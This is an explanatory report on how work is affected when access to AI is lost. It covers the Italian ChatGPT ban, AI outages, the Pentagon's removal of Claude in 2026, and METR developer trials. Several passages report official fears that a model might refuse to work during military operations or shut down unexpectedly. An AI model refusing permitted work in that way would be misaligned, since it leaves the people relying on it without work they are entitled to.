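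Timing can't explain everything, however, because the first week of Bonabi and colleagues' data covers nearly the same days as the 2024 paper. The two papers' findings on beginners also differ. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was slowing beginners down with mistakes they couldn't spot, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Bonabi and colleagues think beginners had relied on ChatGPT too heavily, or lacked the expertise to keep up their output alone. The groups differ somewhat, since one paper's less experienced group includes everyone who joined GitHub from 2017 onwards and the other's includes only the newest quarter. That probably isn't enough to explain why output rose in one study and fell by 15% in the other, so the disagreement is unresolved.

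The papers also differ on which substitutes Italians had. According to the 2024 paper, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, and they are more convincing here because they checked each launch. They also looked for signs that people had switched to Copilot. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written entirely in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects where it supported none of the languages. Switching would produce a gap in that direction, but this gap is too small to distinguish from chance.

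Some Italians got around the ban. Google searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days, and Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper also found more use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. These figures cover the whole population, so nobody knows how many developers were involved. Bonabi and colleagues analyzed the first week separately because they assumed few people would have set up a VPN by then, but the speed of the jump in searches makes that doubtful. If many developers kept using ChatGPT, all three studies understate the harm that losing it would have caused.

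The averages also include developers who had never used ChatGPT. The share who used it regularly is unknown, but if it was a fifth and the ban affected nobody else, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a 32% fall among those users.

Financial analysts were also affected. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. It reports that the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban and that forecasts became less accurate. The drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use, which makes it more likely that the ban was responsible.

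Italy lost access to ChatGPT at a very early stage of adoption, four months after its public release. At the time, developers mostly copied code in and out of a chat window, and nearly all of them had learned to program without ChatGPT. They had had little time to forget their skills, so the Italian studies mainly measure the loss of a useful new tool and provide little evidence of how people would cope after several years of delegating the work.

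### Outages with newer tools

ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives more recent evidence, using figures from Ookla, whose website Downdetector collects complaints about faulty services. Four major AI apps had six days of serious disruption between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, used outages like these to study people who write programs that trade cryptocurrency automatically. Such a program might buy a coin on one exchange and sell it on another for slightly more. Many of these programs operate on the Ethereum network, which publicly records both new programs and trades, so Wu could observe separately whether people were writing new programs and whether their existing ones were working. He matched this record with a registry of 5,868 failures at 30 AI and computing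 providers between January 2025 and October 2026.

An eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI reduced the number of accounts releasing a new trading program to 67% of normal that day. The figure was 82% the next day and 66% the day after, then rose to 123% on the fourth day as delayed work came through. Over the four days, releases were still about 15% below normal.

The best feature of the design is its comparison with other work by the same accounts. They also create many programs unrelated to trading, and the number of accounts doing this barely changed during outages, which makes a general network problem an unlikely explanation. Programs already in use also kept running, and made 99% as many arbitrage trades (buying in one place and selling in another) during outages as at other times. Liquidations, in which a program repays part of a borrower's debt in return for collateral, were well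 below normal, but they depend on sharp price movements, and Wu leaves the reason unresolved.

The estimates are very uncertain. The first-day figure of 67% could plausibly be from 49% to 92%. On Base, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum, the number of operators releasing trading programs fell by only 12% two days after an outage. Ethereum's records don't show who uses AI or who switched to a rival service, and cryptocurrency traders are an unusual group of programmers.

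Even so, the study shows an important difference between using AI to make something and using it to run something. A finished program doesn't need the model that helped write it, whereas a coal plant stops when the coal runs out. A company that had AI write its billing software can keep sending bills through an outage, but if it uses AI to answer customers, the answers stop at once. The billing software will eventually need repairs, and then it matters whether anyone at the company understands the code.

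People can also keep some of what they gain from AI. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept up their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. This is the opposite of deskilling, at least during a short interruption and in a job where the assistant suggested what to say but people still said it themselves.

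Releases fell by half in Italy in 2023 and by a third in Wu's data, but the two drops aren't comparable enough to show a trend. The Italian figure comes from developers of all kinds facing a ban with no end date, while Wu's comes from traders waiting out a day's disruption. When a service will probably be back tomorrow, stopping work may be sensible even for someone who could manage without it.

The effects on financial markets were smaller. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines trading during ChatGPT outages. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Cheng told Lee that fears of one outage shutting down the market were unwarranted, because large institutions have several competing tools.

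That is reassuring if one company fails, but a customer's AI suppliers can fail together if they rely on the same cloud company. Wu found that 27% of the AI disruptions with a stated cause began with the cloud companies whose computers run the models. AI companies gave a cause in only about one report in twenty, so the true share could be quite different.

### The American order of June 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the American government issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week. It offered Mythos 5, a more powerful model, to a restricted group because of its potential for cyberattacks. By that night the company had taken both offline for everyone. This was probably the only quick way to comply, because an account doesn't reveal its owner's citizenship and many foreign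 nationals live in the United States.

ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the order as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Anthropic said the government had not specified its security concerns, and called the matter a "misunderstanding". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for checking new models before release. The government had also clashed with Anthropic that year over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

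The suspension lasted nineteen days and is a weak test of dependence on AI. Nobody had used Fable 5 long enough to lose a skill, and few could have rebuilt a product around it. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers could go back to what they had been using the week before. Organisations with Mythos 5 were worse off, because they lost Fable 5, the most similar model, too. Even complete data on everyone's output during the suspension would mostly show how much better the newest models were than the previous ones.

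The June 2026 episode mainly shows how exposed users are to a foreign government's decisions. In 2023, Italy's own regulator imposed the ban, explained its objections and lifted the ban once OpenAI had responded. Italians who disliked the decision could complain to their own politicians, and they could still reach the service through a VPN because it was running elsewhere. In June 2026, a company in Milan had no comparable way to influence the American government, and a VPN was useless because Anthropic had withdrawn the models everywhere. The company also could not know on 12 June that the models would return on 1 July, so it was hard to choose between waiting and switching suppliers.

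Moving to another American supplier would not have removed this risk. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare, reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the President's order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

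Countries without major AI companies of their own have to rely on developers from a few other countries. Of the 17 model developers in Wu's registry, nine are Chinese, six are American, one is French (Mistral) and one is Canadian (Cohere). A buyer in Brazil or Japan can reduce its risk from breakdowns by using several of them, but most combinations still leave it exposed to decisions by the US or Chinese government.

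Fuel users can stockpile, as Britain did before the miners' strike of 1984–85, but customers who use a model over the internet have nothing to store. The nearest equivalent to a stockpile is a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files so that others can run it on their own computers. No later order can switch off a copy that a hospital or ministry already has. But the organization needs suitable computers and staff who can run them, and without updates its copy will fall further behind the models available online.

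## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the US Department of Defense to stop using Anthropic's Claude models within six months. Its staff were relying on the models in that year's war with Iran. The change took a little over seven months, and most of the work moved to other companies' models. By contrast, users of Fable 5 lost it within hours of the government's order in June 2026.

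### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic had already become the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In February 2026 Claude was still the only leading model that staff could use on classified networks.

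Anthropic's lead was partly luck. A defense official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) said Claude had been the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud service, which supplied the largest share of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Google ran its models on its own cloud, and OpenAI mostly used Microsoft's. Arthur would have called this a small historical event, since a model's fit with Amazon's computers has little to do with how well it reads an intelligence report. Anthropic also worked for its lead. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has said its rivals were less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside customers.

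Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps staff analyse intelligence and choose targets. Claude sorted and summarised the intelligence. GZERO Media (2026) reports that language models let the military process five times as many targets a day.

The Pentagon's leaders seem to have noticed their dependence only in January 2026. After American forces raided Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic calls the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a sign that the company might cut off access. Ma (2026) recounts in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael worried the model might refuse to work during the next raid. He told the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the military depended on one supplier and had no alternative.

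### An order with a moving deadline

The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon said it had no intention of doing either, but it refused to let a supplier restrict what the military could lawfully do.

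On 27 February, the eve of the Iran war, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position six months to do so. Hegseth promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service" (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). He also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using the company's products in their military work. The government normally keeps this label for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on 5 March (Fortune, 2026).

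Six months from the order would have been 27 August, but two Pentagon memos extended the deadline. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a memo of 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, which allowed 180 days, moving the deadline to 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second, nearly identical memo dated 2 April. That memo restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, and dropped the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable risk.

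Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the March memo allowed exemptions from the six-month ramp-down for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative". Units seeking an exemption had to submit a plan for managing the risk.

Anthropic sued, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations Hegseth had made under separate laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Michael had much the same fear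 after the Venezuela raid.

By early October the Pentagon said it no longer used Anthropic's products, but the legal dispute continued. On 20 October, 17 former officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argued that the security grounds were a pretext, as Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop.

### What the Pentagon had to undo

Replacing the model itself takes minutes. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another was simple. Replacing everything that people had built around Claude took longer.

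In March, Air Force Times reported that Maven used many prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of the platform. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon also expected to lose the agents (programs that carry out several steps by themselves) they had made to search large amounts of data.

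A workflow can fail more often with a new model even if that model is nearly as good as the old one. Suppose a workflow has ten steps. If the old model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, about 95% of runs will finish without an error. With a new model that gets each step right 98% of the time, only about 82% will. Somebody then has to find the steps where the new model does worse and rewrite their instructions, even though it might do better on other tasks.

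Defense One's sources said operators would also need to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and reconsider how they shared data with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely too. Operators would then have to check that the replacements worked as expected.

None of this could run on a classified network without security approval. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that software changes there can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

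Users also had to change their habits, the heaviest users most of all. People who work with a model for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers they need to check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

The Pentagon didn't know how much it was using Claude, and reportedly had to ask its commands. It also told contractors to report their reliance on Anthropic. A firm could have depended on Claude without buying it, through other companies' software. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a law firm's advice to contractors, recommends checking that software as well as a firm's own systems.

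Even so, the dependence was fairly shallow. Kahn described Claude in the classified systems as something like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no ability to launch a weapon. Removing a model that controlled equipment directly would probably have been harder.

### Staff who expected a settlement

Many of the people who had to remove Claude did not want to. One contractor told Air Force Times that career IT staff hated the decision because they had only just persuaded operators to use AI. The contractor thought Claude was the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said staff were obeying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but called the change wasteful.

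Staff who had used Claude to query large datasets sometimes went back to doing it by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. This was a general withdrawal on a very small scale. The official who described it gave no figures for the time lost.

Others delayed the removal. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. A chief information officer at another federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

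Waiting could be rational. If rebuilding a unit's workflows takes 1,000 hours and its commander sees a 60% chance that a settlement will make the job unnecessary, waiting would take 400 hours of work on average, plus any hours that rushing at the end adds. In Rhoden's model, owners of European power plants similarly keep a plant open because the carbon price may fall.

A settlement also seemed possible. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some federal officials privately wanted Anthropic back, and that many people at the company thought the two sides had come very close to a deal. Officials were still sending mixed messages in September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The department was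 therefore waiting for a political decision during some of the seven months, and it might have finished sooner if all its staff had believed the order was final.

### Conflicting accounts of the last months

Officials, Palantir and anonymous sources disagree about how quickly and smoothly the change went. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports what Michael told journalists at a conference on 10 September. The BBC reported the end of Claude's use on 5 October, and two Asian news outlets relayed its account in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) and *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) covers what Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on American television.

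| Who | Date | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael | 10 September | About 90% of the move was complete; all Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" |
| The BBC's sources, as relayed by 吳 | October | The military still used Claude until about the start of October, including for operations against Iran |
| Pentagon officials, as relayed by 吳 | October | The department had stopped using Anthropic's products |
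| Shyam Sankar | 11 October | Other models had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact |

Some of these accounts can be reconciled. Michael admitted that about a tenth of the work had not yet moved, and the operations the BBC's sources described may have been part of that tenth. Different parts of the military also moved at different times. On 17 March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that operations in Iran would need more than a month just to begin the change. On 20 March, a Marine colonel quoted by Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* said that his service would not use Claude in Maven. When the appeals court ruled on 25 September, Huamani (2026) wrote in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon could "continue to remove" Claude,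 which suggests that the removal was unfinished.

The disagreement over Maven is harder to settle. If all of Maven had moved months before September, the operations against Iran that still used Claude must have accessed it some other way. That is possible, but Maven was one of the main systems in which the military used Claude. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the exit as a success. The anonymous sources may have been among the staff who opposed the exit.

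Sankar's claim needs similar caution, because Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models and its reputation depended on Maven working throughout. "No operational impact" may also be a narrow claim, since strikes could have gone ahead on schedule while analysts spent extra hours in Excel. A former defense official told the BBC that removing such deeply integrated tools would be painful.

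It is also unclear whether the replacements were better. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. In March the complaint about Grok had been that it was inconsistent, so it may have improved, or users may value different things. Months of improvement in rival models also make it easier to change suppliers, because someone who switched from a February model to an August one could be better off even after having to learn the new one.

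### How the forecasts fared

In February, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might need three months or more to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks, and perhaps twelve months or more to replace what Claude did. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) expected the process to be massively disruptive. Soon afterwards, Saunders gave his estimate of 12 to 18 months for certification.

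The Pentagon's use of Claude reportedly ended about 220 days after the order, more than five weeks past Hegseth's original deadline but only about a week past the one in the April memo. The forecasts of twelve months or more were too long by at least four and a half months. One defense official had expected more leading models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, before the summer, but ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until 31 August.

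The Pentagon had several advantages. It already had contracts with all three rivals, and xAI had agreed to classified use before Trump gave his order. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the blacklisting. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Saunders was also describing the replacement of a whole system, whereas Maven stayed in place and only the model inside it changed. This may explain part of the gap between his estimate and what happened.

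Recertification slows the replacement of an AI model, much as permits and grid connections slow the replacement of a power plant. Engineers can build a wind farm fairly quickly, but the developer first needs planning permission and a grid connection. In Britain, some developers have received connection dates more than ten years ahead. An old coal plant already has its permits and connection, which protects it from competitors that could produce electricity more cheaply. Claude had the same kind of protection, because analysts on a classified network could not use a better model until it had clearance.

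But the Pentagon controls its own approvals, so it could approve replacement suppliers faster. A wind developer has to wait for a planning authority and a network company, which may not share its urgency. The Pentagon could also accept more risk, so the speed of the change doesn't prove that its checks were as thorough as usual.

### More suppliers and more AI

Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of anyone's view of the dispute. In March he said he wanted all the companies on the same terms because he needed redundancy. Sankar said that by October the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application developers could choose among them.

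This should make it easier to change suppliers next time, since several models will already have clearance and staff will know more than one. It offers less protection if suppliers share the same objections. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in February that he would seek the same two limits as Anthropic. According to Scientific American, OpenAI then accepted the Pentagon's terms and added safeguards against surveillance after criticism from staff and the public.

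The Pentagon also used more AI as it removed Claude. GenAI.mil, which is meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials had planned to add Claude too. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data there. ChatGPT needed months of testing even for this lower level of security, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The Pentagon launched a pilot that will use AI to help manage classified information in the same week that the BBC reported the end of Claude's use, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

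Some managers now require staff to use AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of losing Claude.

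The removal is therefore weak evidence of how hard a general withdrawal would be. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four, a factor of 1,000. Sankar's company sells the software, so the figure may well be too high. But even if the true factor were a tenth of that, planning the same strikes without AI would take a hundred times as much labour, from people who still knew how to do it. The staff who went back to Excel in March 2026 were well placed to do so because Claude had been on the classified networks for little more than a year.

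## Programmers who no longer want to work without AI

Programmers started using AI earlier and used it more heavily than most other workers, and by late 2025 some would not give it up even for pay. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, discovered this by accident when it tried to repeat an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on large open-source projects (whose code anybody can read and reuse) that they already knew well. Each submitted about 15 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. The tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts on his blog.

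### METR's second trial

In August 2025 METR began another developer productivity experiment, with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) and described them as unreliable.

The design had hardly changed. Developers described each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, and then recorded how long it took. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

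| Group | Task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The bigger problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and many more developers than before declined to join because of this. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

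Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has eight small tasks that take 2 hours each, or 1.8 with AI, and two large ones that take 20 hours each, or 2 with AI. Using AI for everything cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. If the developer submits only the small tasks, METR measures a saving of 10%.

The study had other faults. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part regardless of what they thought of AI.

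METR repeated the study, but the people most attached to AI did not take part. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks were a minority, though it also thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* therefore goes too far in reporting that METR could not repeat the study.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fable 5's users faced roughly this loss of speed in June 2026, when they had to go back to older models. Because the comparison group also used AI, the result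 can't show how much people would slow down if they lost access to AI altogether.

### Why would someone refuse?

A programmer might refuse to work without AI because the tool is very useful, because using it has become a strong habit, or because they have lost the skill to work without it. Taking the AI away would have very different effects in each case. If the staff in the earlier example had lost only a good tool, their output would fall from 100 reports a week to about 80. If they also had to break a habit, they might have some uncomfortable weeks. Output would stay well below 80 only if they had lost the skill, and then only until they relearned the work.

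There is a fair amount of evidence that the tool is valuable. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks was describing an enormous time saving. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. It had asked an AI model to estimate the salaries, some respondents offered more than their entire pay, and employers receive much of the benefit of faster work.

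Company records also show gains, but smaller ones than individual programmers may feel. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made people more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less. Code review became the bottleneck when firms used AI agents. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

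The gain may be larger inside AI companies. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, cited in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

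AI also lets people do work they could not do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% of whom mentioned work that had been beyond their reach. Someone who uses AI to build a phone app they could not have built alone depends on AI for that work, but has not lost a skill.

Habit is harder to identify. One of METR's participants compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in the experiment's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. They may have acted out of habit, but they were probably paid a fixed sum, in which case they also had a reason to save time by cheating.

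In a 2025 reply that Willison reproduces, METR researcher Nate Rush pointed out that long experience with AI might make developers worse at working without it. The measured speed-up would then rise even if AI had not improved.

A rough calculation suggests that lost skill was not the main reason for the change in METR's results. In the first trial, a task that took 100 minutes unaided would have taken 119 with AI. In the second, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI than without. If lost skill explains the whole change, the task still took 119 minutes with AI, and the unaided time must have risen to 119 / 0.82, or about 145 minutes. It is hard to believe that experienced programmers became 45% slower in less than a year. Better tools, more practice with them, and chance are more likely explanations. But METR's data would not reveal a loss of 5% or 10%.

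METR paid developers $50 an hour, so they did not lose money by working slowly. A task that took 20 hours without AI earned $1,000, while the same task earned $100 if AI cut it to two hours. Developers who still refused to work without AI must have valued their time at more than $50 an hour or disliked the work. Either reason is consistent with AI being a valuable tool or its use being a strong habit, and neither implies that they had lost skill.

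The refusals therefore don't distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers could test for habit by paying people to go without AI for several weeks and seeing whether their reluctance fades. To test for lost skill, they would have to time the same people working without AI on similar tasks before and after a long period of using it. The data on the ten returning developers come closest to this second test, since METR timed some of their unaided work in both trials, but the tasks were different and some developers held back the ones they least wanted to do without AI. METR has suggested repeating its salary question with a real chance that respondents lose AI for a month. That would show more reliably how much people value AI, and testing their unaided work during the month could show how well they cope.

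### Learning with an assistant

There is better evidence about how AI affects skill in people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes skills people already have from those they are still forming, and notes that the same person can be an expert in one area and a beginner in another. Records of how people use AI at work mostly cover existing skills, while learning experiments mostly cover new ones.

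Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and half also had a chatbot that could write the entire solution on request. All the programmers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

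The programmers who had used AI scored about 50% on the quiz on average, and the others about 65%. The paper puts the gap at 17%, but it also reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%. Those with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned from fixing theirs.

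How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered as much as whether they had it. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six groups.

| Use of AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
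| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, slightly better than the programmers who had no AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI and still learn, but the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods. Stronger or more curious programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary that the analysis does not establish that the method caused the score. An experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each person a way of using the chatbot would be a better test.

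Participants also spent less than an hour learning one library, Trio, which they did not need for their jobs, and took the quiz straight afterwards. The result shows that people who used AI learned less, not that they forgot anything they had known. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to have a larger effect, because agents require even less of the user. That seems plausible, though they tested only a chatbot.

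Jošt and colleagues found a similar pattern in a longer study, which followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks as they learned React, a tool for building websites. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), students who relied more on AI acquired less skill, and the pattern appeared within weeks. But students who find a course difficult may turn to AI more often, so the correlation doesn't show that using AI caused them to learn less.

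### Fewer novices, fewer experts

A profession can lose the ability to work without AI even if none of its members forget how. Experienced programmers retire or change careers, and somebody has to replace them. If employers use AI for the simple tasks that beginners used to learn on, they have less reason to hire beginners.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 experienced programmers and 5% of them leave each year. Novices take five years to become experienced, and the industry hires enough of them to replace the 50 who leave. If employers halve their hiring of novices, the number of experienced programmers stays the same for five years, because people hired earlier are still finishing their training. After ten years it has fallen to about 890. If employers then restore hiring to its old level, the number keeps falling for another five years, until the new recruits are experienced. By then about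 800 are left, a fifth fewer than at the start, though they are as skilled as before.

A loss of skill is easy to miss because its effects are delayed. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI's output can hide a decline in employees' abilities. Managers see finished code, conclude that they need fewer staff, and notice the loss only when something unusual breaks. Rohde offers this as a theory and presents no new data. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* similarly argues that a junior developer who learned poorly in 2025 would not normally take on senior work until 2030 to 2035, so any shortage of capable senior developers would appear only then.

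Young programmers have had a harder time finding work. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of older developers held up much better, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners first.

But other things changed at the same time. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. American interest rates then rose from near zero in early 2022 to over 5% in 2023, which made new projects more expensive to finance. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made American companies deduct software development costs over several years instead of all at once. Job advertisements for developers were already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Companies that stop growing often cut entry-level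 hiring first, so a slump could affect young workers most even without AI. Rohde cites Salesforce, which said AI had reduced its need to hire some engineers, but Salesforce sells AI and has an obvious reason to say so.

Fewer students are also choosing computer science. In fall 2026, undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges. Graduate enrolment has fallen more steeply. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students can't explain the drop.

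Fear of AI is probably part of the explanation. If students avoid programming because they expect AI to do it, that is the anticipatory disinvestment Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can happen even if the expectation is wrong. But a weak job market would discourage applicants whatever its cause. Some students may have moved to data science, which American statistics usually classify separately. Many graduate students in computing come from abroad, so tighter visa rules may explain much of the larger fall among them.

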